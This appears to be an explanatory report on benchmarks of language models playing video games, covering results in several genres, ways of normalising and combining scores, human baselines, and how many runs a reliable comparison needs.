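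Astra's run shows that a language model can win the game under favourable conditions. One win in three attempts is weak evidence of how often it would win, especially since the attempts stopped at the first success. The run is also not a BALROG result, because BALROG gives every model the same simple harness and reports average progress instead of the best attempt.

*SpeedrunBench* tests how quickly a model can reach the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue. The model plays from screenshots, and the benchmark counts the frames until it gets the badge. The Game Boy shows about 60 frames a second, so 3,600 frames is about a minute of game time. Fujinuma and colleagues argue that a benchmark of this kind will stay useful after models learn to finish a game, because there is almost always a faster route to find.

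| Player | Frames to the first badge | Game time | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human world record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |

A fourth model, Kimi K3, stalled near the start, around the point where the player receives the Pokédex, an in-game encyclopedia.

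The world record is hard to match because speedrunners have spent decades searching for faster routes. A model that takes four times as long may still be playing as well as an ordinary player. Orak compares models with novices on the same stretch of the story, and in 2025 GPT-5 had already scored about as well as the novices. GPT-5 had an easier task, though, because Orak gave it prepared text and a path-finding tool.

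Fujinuma and colleagues also gave models the recorded button presses from Opus 5's run and asked them to shorten the run. After 200 attempts, none had saved more than 1% of the frames. In a long role-playing game, one bad edit early on can alter everything that follows and ruin the rest of the recording.

### Action and racing: short levels, slow routes

Most models made little progress in commercial games in 2025. The best model Zhang and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of *VideoGameBench*, which includes action games and other genres.

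By 2026 a few models could finish short platform levels, but slowly. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing from screenshots, took 9,498 frames to finish the first level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario. Percentages reported by Fujinuma and colleagues imply a human record of about 1,730 frames, so the model took about five and a half times as long.

Models did much better when they could write out a whole run in advance, watch it fail and revise it. Starting from nothing, five of six models completed the SuperTux level within 200 attempts, and the fastest took 1,918 frames. On the first level of Super Mario Land, Claude Opus 5 finished in 2,835 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 3,271 and Grok 4.6 in 3,417.

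Most models produced slower runs when given a working example. Fujinuma and colleagues gave seven models a slow 9,498-frame run to improve, and all seven produced runs within 12% of its length. The five models that had succeeded from scratch were 3.8 to 4.9 times faster without the example than with it. One likely reason is that each attempt returned only a single result, which made small edits safer than trying a new route. The example did help GLM 5.2, which never reached the goal without one.

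The researchers then let models test up to 200 versions of the run before each submission. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cut the SuperTux run to 1,847 frames, within 7% of the record. On Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after about 220,000 tested versions and 114 hours. These times measure persistent search on one fixed level. Reacting to a level as it appears would require different skills.

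Fujinuma and colleagues applied the same method to a very good complete run of Super Mario Bros., which a person had assembled frame by frame with software tools in 2003. GPT-5.6 Sol removed three of the run's 18,834 frames. Other people had already improved on the 2003 run, so the model's version was not a new record.

Models made less progress in racing. In SuperTuxKart, every model started from a 168-second lap by a computer-controlled driver and ended with a time between 165 and 168 seconds. The human record is about 64 seconds, judging by the ratios Fujinuma and colleagues report. Under the standard limits, no model reached the human record in any game, and the best average time was more than twice the record.

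*GameWorld*, from April 2026, covers action games more broadly, since they make up most of its 34 games. Ouyang and colleagues report a success rate, which is the share of runs that reach the target, and a progress score from 0 to 1. If a task asks for ten coins and the run ends with six, progress could be 0.6 while success is 0.

In tests of 18 combinations of model and control method, agents often made substantial progress but seldom completed tasks reliably, and even the best performed far below human level. They did comparatively well in games that required quick reactions or symbolic reasoning, but poorly where they had to time an action, find their way through a space or coordinate many steps.

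GameWorld normally pauses the game while the model thinks, so its quick-reaction tasks, where models get good results, test whether the model chooses the right response, not whether it responds in time. The model still has to judge timing within the game, such as how long to hold a key for a jump of a given length.

### Puzzle and simulation

Orak's puzzle scores were very uneven, and later results are for harder puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on unfamiliar puzzle-like games in September 2026, at a cost of about $26,000. The harness let the model choose what notes to keep as it played.

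Astra also finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game in which the player places linked doorways on walls, floors and ceilings. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze ran the experiment. It took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls (requests from the model to other software), and would have cost $571 at standard prices. The game paused while the model analysed screenshots and planned its next inputs.

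The run is notable because Portal requires the kind of spatial navigation that GameWorld's agents had done poorly a few months earlier. However, the harness also supplied information about the character's position, which a human player has to judge from the view. CozyBlaze said the run shouldn't count as a benchmark. It was a single playthrough, and pausing removed the time pressure from puzzles that require quick movement.

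In simulation games, GPT-5 made much more profit than novices in Stardew Valley in 2025, and three models scored 75 in Minecraft. The tasks were short, with Minecraft limited to 100 steps.

A much longer Minecraft test in 2026 lasted 141 hours. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any other AI system, but spent several hours growing potatoes after an exploding monster killed its character. This kind of failure can't show up in Orak's item tasks, because a run ends long before a model has to rebuild after a serious setback and return to its original aim. One episode isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

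### Adventure

Adventure games suit language models in some respects, since much of the play is reading. In Orak, o3-mini scored 91.7 in Ace Attorney, slightly above the novices, and GPT-4o scored 85.3. GPT-5, a newer model, averaged only 59.1, and its runs varied widely. The average alone isn't enough to tell whether GPT-5 chose the wrong evidence or took too many steps.

The top scores varied less on Her Story. Six of the seven models that Park and colleagues class as proprietary scored between 62.9 and 74.9, close to the novices' 72.6. The seventh, GPT-4o mini, scored 21.2.

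Both tasks are narrow for the genre. In 2025, agents did much worse on the complete stories in *FlashAdventure*, where they struggled to reach the endings and remained well behind people. A full story requires the player to remember a clue from one scene and use it much later, while each of Orak's courtroom scenes keeps the relevant evidence in a list.

This difficulty is greater in older text adventures. *TextQuests* (Center for AI Safety, 2025) uses 25 games that Infocom released in the 1980s. A game can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions. Models can't use external tools, so they have to explore, learn from mistakes and keep track of a long history by themselves. Because these games don't require players to interpret images or move quickly, failures in them are easier to attribute to planning or memory than failures in Portal or Super Mario.

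### Difficulty matters more than genre

GPT-6 Astra's win rate in Slay the Spire falls from 98% to 17% when only the difficulty changes. Orak's 2025 results also varied widely within genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, won all its StarCraft II matches but averaged only 52 in Slay the Spire. A statement such as "models are good at strategy games" therefore means little unless it specifies the difficulty and the standard of comparison.

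The best models of late 2026 can complete games that once seemed out of reach, including NetHack and Portal. Expert players are still clearly better at Slay the Spire on its hardest setting and at reaching the first Pokémon badge quickly. Models came closest to expert level on short platform levels that they could replay thousands of times.

Models have trouble with long runs in several genres. They play worse in the second half of Slay the Spire, GameWorld's agents struggled to coordinate many steps, and Astra lost its way in Minecraft after a setback. The tests differ greatly, so these results don't establish a common cause.

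The strength of the evidence also differs by genre. SpireClimb reports how often current models win, whereas the NetHack and Portal results each rest on one completed run. The scores above for Street Fighter III, StarCraft II, Stardew Valley and the two adventure games in Orak come from 2025 models. Because models have improved rapidly at Slay the Spire, these older scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

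## How are scores from different games put on one scale?

Games are scored in different units, so an average of raw scores mostly reflects whichever game has the largest numbers. On the *lmgame-Bench* leaderboard, GPT-5 has higher raw scores than o1, an older OpenAI model, in Super Mario, Sokoban, Candy Crush and Tetris, while o1 is ahead in Ace Attorney and 2048. Scores in 2048 run into the thousands, and o1's lead there, 7,580 to about 5,771, is large enough that a plain average of the six raw scores would put o1 first, by 1,441 to 1,321. The leaderboard's own average uses normalised scores and puts GPT-5 first, by 75.1 to 46.5.

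A *normalised score* is a raw score rescaled using reference points, such as the highest possible score or a human player's score. Researchers must choose the reference points and how to combine the scores from different games. Either choice can change which model ranks first.

### Share of the maximum

The simplest method divides by the highest possible score:

normalised score = 100 × raw score / maximum score

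Park and colleagues use this method for Orak. Street Fighter III has ten stages, for example, so each cleared stage is worth 10 points. The method needs no human players, and a reader can easily convert the result back into stages.

However, the maximum is defined differently in different games. In Street Fighter III, it is the end of the single-player mode. Stardew Valley has no obvious maximum profit, so Park and colleagues use the 956 gold that a human expert earned. A better player could therefore score above 100. In 2048, they set the maximum at 20,000 points, their estimate of a player's total when the 2,048 tile appears, and count any higher total as 100.

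Equal steps on the scale can also represent very unequal achievements. If every new tile in 2048 were a 2, building a tile worth 2^k would earn (k − 1) × 2^k points. A player who built a 512 tile would have 4,096 points and an Orak score of about 20. Building a 1,024 tile would raise the Orak score to about 46, and building a 2,048 tile would complete the task. A scale that counted doublings would give the player with the 512 tile 80 out of 100, because reaching 512 takes eight of the ten doublings from 2 to 2,048.

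A score of zero can be misleading too, because a player with no skill may still earn points. Many models earned 20 points in Baba Is You largely by accident. In Orak's Super Mario, the character always runs to the right, so even random jumps cover some distance.

### From random play to human play

Research on Atari games popularised a formula that deals with the problem of zero. It produces the *human-normalised score*:

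human-normalised score = 100 × (x − r) / (h − r)

Here x is the model's score. The *random baseline*, r, is the score of a player that picks actions at random, and the *human baseline*, h, is the score of a stated group of people. A result of 0 means the model plays no better than chance, and 100 means it matches that group. Results can be negative or exceed 100.

A normalised score can depend heavily on the reference points chosen. In Orak's Street Fighter III test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 out of 100, compared with 10.0 for a random player and 20.0 for three novices. If the random player's score is set to 0%, Gemini scores 33% when the novices' average is set to 100%, but only about 4% when the maximum score is set to 100%.

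| Scale | Calculation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum | 13.3 / 100 | 13.3% |
| Distance from random play to the maximum | (13.3 − 10) / (100 − 10) | 3.7% |
| Distance from random play to novice play | (13.3 − 10) / (20 − 10) | 33% |

All three figures come from the same play, in which Gemini cleared an average of 1.3 stages, compared with 1.0 for the random player and 2.0 for the novices. A reader who saw only "3.7%" would conclude that the model could hardly play. A reader who saw only "33%" might think it was a third of the way to human ability, but the human baseline here is beginners who, on average, lose in the third stage.

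Random play is also a useful reference point in 2048, where a random player averaged 5.5 and the novices scored 22.7. Gemini's raw score of 5.1 is positive but below the random average, so its human-normalised score is −2%. o3-mini scored 25.3, above the novices, so its normalised score is 115%.

The formula becomes unstable when people do little better than chance. In Street Fighter III, novices clear an average of only one more stage than the random player, so the two best models, with 33.3 points each, reach 233%, and Llama-3.2-1B, which cleared no stages, gets −100%. The gap also depends on very few people. The novices' scores average 20, with a standard deviation of 20, so if each novice contributed one score, they must have cleared zero, two and four stages. Without the best novice, their average would equal the random player's, and the formula would divide by zero. Removing the weakest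 instead would lower Gemini's score from 33% to 17%.

The random baseline also depends on the harness. Park and colleagues' random player chooses from the same ready-made moves as the models. A player pressing random buttons would probably do worse, which would make every model look better by comparison.

Park and colleagues report a random baseline for only these two games, so readers can't calculate a human-normalised score for all of Orak. They can divide each score by the novices' score, but this again assumes an unskilled player would score zero.

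### Partial credit for unfinished games

Some tasks end in either success or failure. In BALROG, Paglieri and colleagues score each run of BabyAI, MiniHack and Baba Is AI as either 0 or 100. Such scores are easy to interpret, but they can't distinguish between models when all of them fail. On two of the five kinds of MiniHack task, no model succeeded even once in 2024.

A *progress score* gives partial credit:

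progress score = 100 × milestones reached / total milestones

BALROG uses this method for Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft with 22 achievements ranging from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. GPT-4o scored 33.1 with text alone, equivalent to about seven achievements. In GameWorld, Ouyang and colleagues report progress and success separately, so readers can distinguish a model that often gets halfway through its tasks from one that finishes half of them.

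The designer decides what counts as a milestone and how much each is worth. Orak's 12 story events in Pokémon Red count equally, so leaving the player's house earns as much as defeating the gym leader Brock. Three of the events are getting a map, buying a Poké Ball and catching a new Pokémon, and players of the original game can beat Brock without doing any of them. A model that beat Brock and missed only those three events would score 75 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed ten of the 12 events in every run, for a score of 83.3.

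NetHack needed a more elaborate solution. The game has its own points, but people win with totals anywhere from a few hundred thousand to several million, so points are a poor measure of how close a player is to winning. Paglieri and colleagues built a measure from a collection of games played by people. For each game they recorded which dungeon levels the player reached, which experience levels the character gained, and whether the player won. They then calculated how often players who reached a given level went on to win:

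progress = 100 × the larger of P(win | dungeon level reached) and P(win | experience level reached)

P(win | …) is the probability of winning for players who got that far. The starting levels count as 0 and a win as 100. If 1,000 people reached a certain dungeon level and 30 of them won, reaching that level is worth 3 points. If the character's experience level is worth 5, the run scores 5, the higher of the two.

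This is better than giving every floor the same value, because the human games show which levels bring a player closer to winning. But the probabilities describe the people who reached those levels. They had usually built up a strong character on the way down, while a model that hurries down every staircase can arrive with a weak character and little chance of survival. Because the formula takes the larger of the two values, the model still gets full credit for its depth.

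The scale also gives few points for progress early in the game, because most people survive that stage without going on to win. In the 2024 text-only test, the best model, o1-preview, averaged 1.57, and seven of the 13 models scored exactly 0. The best single run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro with images, reached only dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. A model could improve noticeably at this stage and gain less than a point.

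### Fewer actions or less time

Once several models can finish a game, completion no longer separates them, but the number of actions they need still can. The puzzle-like games of ARC-AGI-3 compare a model's actions with those people needed. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

efficiency = 100 × reference number of actions / model's number of actions

A model that takes twice as many actions as the reference player scores 50. The same calculation works for time. In the Pokémon Blue speedrun, Claude Opus 5 took about four times as long as the human record, so its efficiency is 25.

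An efficiency score needs a rule for failed runs, and that rule can end up awarding points for failure. Efficiency makes up 30% of Orak's score for Ace Attorney, where the reference numbers for the three cross-examinations are 11, 3 and 4 steps. Park and colleagues count a failed cross-examination as 50 steps. Their formula gives 50 steps a low efficiency rather than zero, so a model that fails all three still earns 3.7 points for efficiency.

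An action isn't a fixed unit either. In Orak's Pokémon Red, the same model would need far fewer steps with the path-finding tool than without it. Counting actions also leaves out thinking time, so a model that takes ten minutes to find a move gets the same credit as one that takes a second.

### Ranks and ratings

The average rank, which Park and colleagues use for their overall comparison, needs no reference points at all:

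average rank = (place in game 1 + … + place in game G) / G

Ranking the models within each game puts every game on the same scale, but it discards the size of the differences. In Darkest Dungeon, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the first three places with scores of 93.7, 93.4 and 92.9, so GPT-5 ranked two places below Gemini with a score only 0.8 points lower. In Slay the Spire, GPT-5 ranked just one place below Gemini, although it scored 26.2 and Gemini scored 51.9.

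The way ties are ranked can also affect the result. Eight of Orak's 15 models, including GPT-4o, scored exactly 20 in Baba Is You. If tied models share the average of the places they occupy, all eight get 8.5, and the average ranks across the 12 games are 3.54 for both Gemini and GPT-5 and 3.75 for GPT-4o. If tied models all take the best of those places, the averages are 3.33 for Gemini, 3.42 for GPT-4o and 3.50 for GPT-5, which puts GPT-4o ahead of GPT-5 even though no scores have changed. Both sets of figures come from the published averages and differ slightly from the ranks that Park and colleagues report.

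A model's rank also depends on which other models are compared. If the eight open-source models were left out and tied models were each given the average of the places they occupy, Gemini would be ahead of GPT-5, with an average rank of 3.00 against 3.04, instead of tying with it.

When models play directly against each other, researchers can calculate ratings from the results. Elo ratings, best known from chess, turn the difference between two players' ratings into an expected probability of winning:

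P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

Ri and Rj are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each player a 50% chance. A 200-point lead gives the stronger player about a 76% chance, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

Park and colleagues estimate the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It looks for the ratings under which the observed results are most likely, which means making this sum as large as possible:

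sum over all pairs of [wins of i over j × log P(i beats j) + wins of j over i × log P(j beats i)]

The program adjusts the ratings step by step. It raises a model's rating if the model won more often than expected from its current rating, and lowers it if the model won less often. Only the differences between ratings matter, so Park and colleagues shift all the ratings so that they average 1,500. For StarCraft II, they replace wins with the difference in army strength at the end of a match, so a decisive win counts for more than a narrow one.

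A rating describes a model's strength within one group of opponents, so 1,600 among weak models can represent worse play than 1,400 among strong ones. The method also fails for a model that wins every match, because a higher rating always fits its results slightly better and no finite rating fits best. Unbeaten records are common when each pair plays only once, as in Orak's StarCraft II matches. A single number per model also can't represent results where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

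Researchers can extend this approach to games without opponents by treating each game as a match that the model with the higher score wins. In Orak, GPT-5 wins seven games and loses five against each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Seven wins to five corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points in a two-player comparison, so this method ranks GPT-5 first.

### Orak's twelve games combined in three ways

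Even the ranking of the three leading models in Orak depends on the method. The table compares three methods on the 2025 scores, which are the average share of the maximum, the published average rank, and the average of each score divided by the novices' score.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the maximum | 59.7 | 57.8 | 53.9 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
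| Average of score / novice score | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Gemini leads on all three scales, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a clear third when scores are measured against the novices' scores. In the last row, Gemini and GPT-4o also appear almost level with the novices, but on the first scale the novices average 67.2, well ahead of all three models.

StarCraft II causes most of the change. The novices won only once, for an average score of 33.3, so Gemini's and GPT-4o's perfect scores become ratios of 3.0. None of the three models has a ratio above 1.5 in any other game. StarCraft II accounts for 0.25 of Gemini's average of 0.96 and 0.25 of GPT-4o's average of 0.94. Without it, the averages are 0.77 for Gemini, 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.75 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 moves from last to first.

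The result would also be different if more novices had won their matches:

| Novices who win at StarCraft II | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (the actual result) | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

If the novices had never won, their average would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The ranking of three language models therefore depends on how one or two beginners did in a single match.

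Dividing by a human score also gives the most weight to games that the novices found hard. The novices scored 20 in Street Fighter III and 100 in Super Mario, so one more point in Street Fighter III raises a model's average as much as five more in Super Mario. A researcher might want this weighting but should choose it deliberately.

The average share of the maximum also depends on StarCraft II. Without that game, GPT-5 would lead with 60.8, ahead of Gemini with 56.0 and GPT-4o with 49.7. Each game has the same weight, but a game with scores from 0 to 100 affects the ranking far more than Darkest Dungeon, where the three models are less than a point apart.

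Counting tasks instead of games would change the weights again. Orak averages its eight Minecraft tasks into one score. If each of the 19 tasks counted equally, Minecraft would make up 42% of the total. The averages would rise to 65.3 for Gemini, 63.4 for GPT-5 and 60.2 for GPT-4o, because Minecraft is one of the stronger games for all three models. Their ranking would stay the same.

### Mean, median and other averages

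The ordinary average, or mean, is sensitive to extreme values such as the ratio of 3.0 in StarCraft II. Three common alternatives handle such values differently.

The *median* is the middle value. With 12 games, it is the mean of the sixth and seventh scores in order of size. The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the values and averages the rest, which here means dropping three games at each end. The *geometric mean* multiplies the values and takes a root:

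geometric mean = (x1 × x2 × … × xG)^(1/G)

The next table shows all four averages for Orak's results, calculated first from the share of the maximum and then from the ratio of the model's score to the novices'.

| Average | Gemini, share | GPT-5, share | GPT-4o, share | Gemini, ratio | GPT-5, ratio | GPT-4o, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.7 | 57.8 | 53.9 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Median | 63.4 | 66.1 | 51.6 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
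| Interquartile mean | 63.8 | 59.0 | 53.2 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 47.4 | 46.5 | 42.1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Gemini leads in five of the eight comparisons and GPT-5 in three. The gaps are often small, and every score in the calculation comes from only a few runs.

The median is the least sensitive to extreme results, but it ignores how high or low most of the scores are. GPT-4o's median share of 51.6 is the average of its two middle results, Pokémon Red and Her Story. This is a serious drawback for a benchmark meant to test general ability, because the model could have scored zero in its five weakest games and kept the same median.

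The interquartile mean uses six games instead of two, so it reflects more of the results while still excluding the StarCraft II ratio for Gemini and GPT-4o. But it removes different games for different models. GPT-5's StarCraft II ratio, for example, is a moderate 0.75 and stays in its average. The method also discards each model's three worst games, which may be the ones a developer needs to know about.

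The geometric mean of the ratios of a model's scores to the novices' scores equals the model's geometric mean divided by the novices' geometric mean. Every model is divided by the same number, so the human scores can't change the order of the models. In the table, the order is Gemini, GPT-5, GPT-4o both before and after dividing, and it would be the same if two novices had won at StarCraft II.

A single score of zero makes a model's geometric mean zero, regardless of its other scores. In Orak, o3-mini had the fourth-best average rank, but it scored 0 in Pokémon Red, so its geometric mean over the 12 games is 0. All eight open-source models also have at least one zero and would tie with o3-mini. The geometric mean also doesn't work with human-normalised scores below zero, so it can't be used for models that play worse than chance.

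Another option is to count any ratio above 1 as 1, so that playing better than the novices in one game can't make up for failure in another. The averages are then 0.80 for GPT-5, 0.78 for Gemini and 0.71 for GPT-4o. This suits a researcher who wants to know how broadly a model matches people, but it is a poor choice for tracking progress beyond human level, because the cap removes any improvement above 1.

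Averages also aren't directly comparable when some results are missing, especially if models tend to do badly in the missing games. Grok 4 is third on the *lmgame-Bench* leaderboard with an average of 52.2, but that average covers four games instead of six because it has no score for Super Mario or Ace Attorney.

### Whose score is the human baseline?

"Human level" can refer to the performance of anyone from a beginner to a world champion. Orak uses three novices. Early Atari research used one professional games tester, so readers couldn't tell how much human scores vary from person to person. A tester also has experience with games in general but isn't necessarily an expert at any particular one.

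Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using world records for Atari games instead. A record is public, and researchers can't lower the baseline by recruiting weak players. It is also much harder to match, because it is the best result from many people, some of whom practised a single game for years. In Street Fighter III, an expert who cleared all ten stages would raise the human baseline from 20 to 100, and Gemini's human-normalised score would drop from 33% to 3.7%.

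Between these extremes, researchers can recruit a group and describe it carefully. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the card-game test, does this in unusual detail. Its 15 participants came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. They earned $30 an hour, plus a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 of the game's 21 objectives, or 50% for reaching 15.

People and models used the same game engine and had nearly the same information, although people saw it in a clearer layout with colours and boxes. Epoch AI strongly discouraged them from looking for help on the internet. They had ten playthroughs, and their score was the better of the last two. They could stop early if they announced beforehand which two playthroughs would count.

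Taking the better of two results raises the score. A player who is equally likely to reach 8 or 12 objectives averages 10 in a single playthrough, but 11 if only the better of two playthroughs counts. Epoch AI counts the better result for both people and models. Comparing a model's best result with a human average would give the model an unfair advantage.

Two of the 15 participants dropped out early, and the published results exclude them. If people who were doing badly were more likely to quit, the remaining average is too high. For example, if the other 13 averaged 10 objectives and the two who left would have reached 4 each, the average for all 15 would be 9.2. Recruiting from the creators' own networks could also have produced a group more interested in games than the general public. Pay and bonuses probably also raised scores, because they gave people a reason to keep trying at a game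 that takes an experienced player two to four hours per playthrough.

Epoch AI's chart shows the percentage of the 21 objectives that each model achieved, with separate lines for the average and best human participants. Because the models' scores aren't divided by a human score, a later study with different participants would change the lines but not the models' scores.

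## How many runs does a reliable average need?

Testing the same model again can give a noticeably different average. Park and colleagues report two averages for GPT-4o in Slay the Spire with the same prompting strategy, 23.6 in their main ranking and 36.0 in a comparison of strategies. They don't explain the difference, but chance alone could produce it, because each average comes from three runs with very different scores. To judge whether one model plays better than another, a reader needs to know how much each average would vary between repeated tests.

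### Why scores vary

Some variation comes from the game, such as the random new tiles in 2048. Park and colleagues also tested o3, an OpenAI model outside their main ranking, on 2048. The model built a 1,024 tile in two of five runs, and its scores averaged 34.9 with a standard deviation of 23.4.

The model also adds variation because it usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Orak's Super Mario stage has the same layout every time, so most of the differences between runs come from the model's replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on that stage had a standard deviation of 14.4 around an average of 38.0.

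Park and colleagues ran Slay the Spire at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most likely token. They also used a single seed, the number from which the game generates its random content. Gemini's three runs still had a standard deviation of 31.9. One possible reason is that a provider's servers can round calculations slightly differently from one request to the next, which can change a token and then a card choice.

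Small differences early in a run can grow into large differences in score. Gemini's average of 51.9 and its standard deviation are consistent with one run that scored 15 and two that scored about 70. A score of 15 means the model lost to the first boss. GPT-5's figures are consistent with two runs of 15 and one of about 49. Much of the gap between the two models therefore depends on Gemini having one more run that got past the first boss.

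Long games magnify small differences in how often models decide correctly. If a run requires 100 correct decisions and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 37% of its runs. At 98%, it completes about 13%. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 67 strategic requests to the model per run of Slay the Spire 2. Simple code or a faster model handled about 500 smaller decisions.

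Models and games change over time. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and two companies can offer the same model with different limits. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tested models on 70 short text games with hidden rules. They used GPT-5.5 through Amazon, which limited it to 272,000 tokens of text at a time instead of the usual million, so the harness had to drop the oldest steps of some long games. Cheng and colleagues had to compare agents on two slightly different versions of Slay the Spire 2 because the developer released an update between their batches of runs.

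More runs average out random variation, but they don't correct for changes such as an update between one model's runs and another's. In that case, extra runs make the measured difference more precise, but the comparison is still unfair.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The *standard deviation* describes how much single runs differ from one another. For n runs with scores x1 to xn and an average of m, it is:

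s = √( sum of (xi − m)² / (n − 1) )

More runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation but don't make it smaller. The *standard error* describes the uncertainty of the average, and it does shrink:

standard error = s / √n

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. A 95% *confidence interval* turns it into a range:

interval = m ± t × s / √n

The factor t in a 95% confidence interval falls from 4.30 for three runs to 2.09 for 20, because more runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation, s. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average.

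| Runs | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 s | 2.48 s |
| 4 | 0.50 s | 1.59 s |
| 5 | 0.45 s | 1.24 s |
| 10 | 0.32 s | 0.72 s |
| 20 | 0.22 s | 0.47 s |

In their main results, Park and colleagues print the standard deviation after a ± sign, which a reader could easily mistake for a confidence interval. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval is about two and a half times as wide as the printed range, and with 20 runs it is about half as wide. Gemini's Super Mario result, printed as 38.0 ± 14.4, comes from 20 runs, so its standard error is 3.2 and its 95% interval is 31.3 to 44.7.

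An appendix to Orak gives confidence intervals for GPT-4o, and the formula fails in two of them. The interval for Slay the Spire is 23.6 ± 54.9, which extends to −31, although no run can score below zero. The formula works best when scores roughly follow a bell curve, and the scores from these three runs don't because they mostly depend on one boss fight. GPT-4o won all four of its StarCraft II matches, so the formula gives 100 ± 0.00, even though four wins can't rule out a later loss.

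### Four matches of StarCraft II

An interval of ±0.00 implies that GPT-4o would never lose. Four identical results have a standard deviation of zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, however few matches the model played.

Wins and losses need a different method. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval excludes a win rate if a result as high as the observed one, or as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance of occurring. For four wins in four matches, the lower limit is the rate p at which:

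p⁴ = 0.025, so p = 0.40

GPT-4o's record is therefore compatible with any true win rate from 40% to 100%. The next table applies the method to every StarCraft II result in Orak. The reported standard deviations confirm that each model played four matches. For example, three wins and one loss give 75 ± 50.

| Wins in four | Models | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o | 40% to 100% |
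| 3 | GPT-4o mini | 19% to 99% |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | 7% to 93% |
| 1 | GPT-5, o3-mini | 1% to 81% |
| 0 | All eight open-source models in the ranking | 0% to 60% |

Gemini's four wins and GPT-5's single win look like a clear difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, shows how often chance would produce one this large. The two models won five of their eight matches between them. If they were equally good, each of the 56 ways to distribute five wins over eight matches would be equally likely. Four of these give Gemini all four of its matches, and four others give GPT-5 all four of its own:

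p = (4 + 4) / 56 = 0.14

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. If each model plays four matches, the difference is significant only when one model wins all four and the other wins none (p = 0.03). Even if the models' true win rates were 90% and 10%, the test would detect the difference less than half the time.

A large p-value doesn't show that the models are equally good. Gemini may well be much better at StarCraft II, but eight matches are too few to establish it.

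These matches also matter to the overall ranking, because Gemini's plain average over Orak's 12 games is only 1.9 points above GPT-5's. A second StarCraft II win would have raised GPT-5's score in that game by 25 points and its average by 2.1, putting it ahead of Gemini.

The uncertainty of the whole gap can be estimated by adding up the squared standard errors of both models in every game:

standard error of the gap = (1/12) × √( sum of s²/n over both models and all games )

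The standard error is about 3.9 points, twice the gap of 1.9. This is an underestimate, because Gemini's four wins were counted as certain. Baba Is You, StarCraft II and Slay the Spire account for about four fifths of the total variance. Giving both models 20 runs in each of these three games would cut the standard error to about 2.2, while extra runs of Darkest Dungeon would hardly change it.

### Choosing the number of runs

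Researchers can estimate how many runs they need before they start:

runs per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

δ is the difference to detect, and σ² is the variance of single runs, averaged over the two models. The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists.

In Slay the Spire, Gemini averaged 51.9 with a standard deviation of 31.9, and GPT-5 averaged 26.2 with a standard deviation of 19.4:

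σ² = (31.9² + 19.4²) / 2 = 697

runs per model = 2 × 2.8² × 697 / 25.7² = 16.5

Each model had three runs but would need about 17. For a win rate p, the variance of a single run is p(1 − p), so distinguishing a 75% win rate from a 50% one takes 55 to 60 runs per model, depending on the version of the sample-size formula.

| Comparison | Results | Runs needed per model or setup | Runs made |
|---|---|---|---|
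| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, Slay the Spire | 51.9 and 26.2 | 17 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, Super Mario | 38.0 and 31.6 | 61 | 20 |
| One model with and without written strategy guides, Slay the Spire 2 | 60% and 30% wins | 40 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Slay the Spire at its hardest | 20% and 17% wins | about 2,600 | not given |

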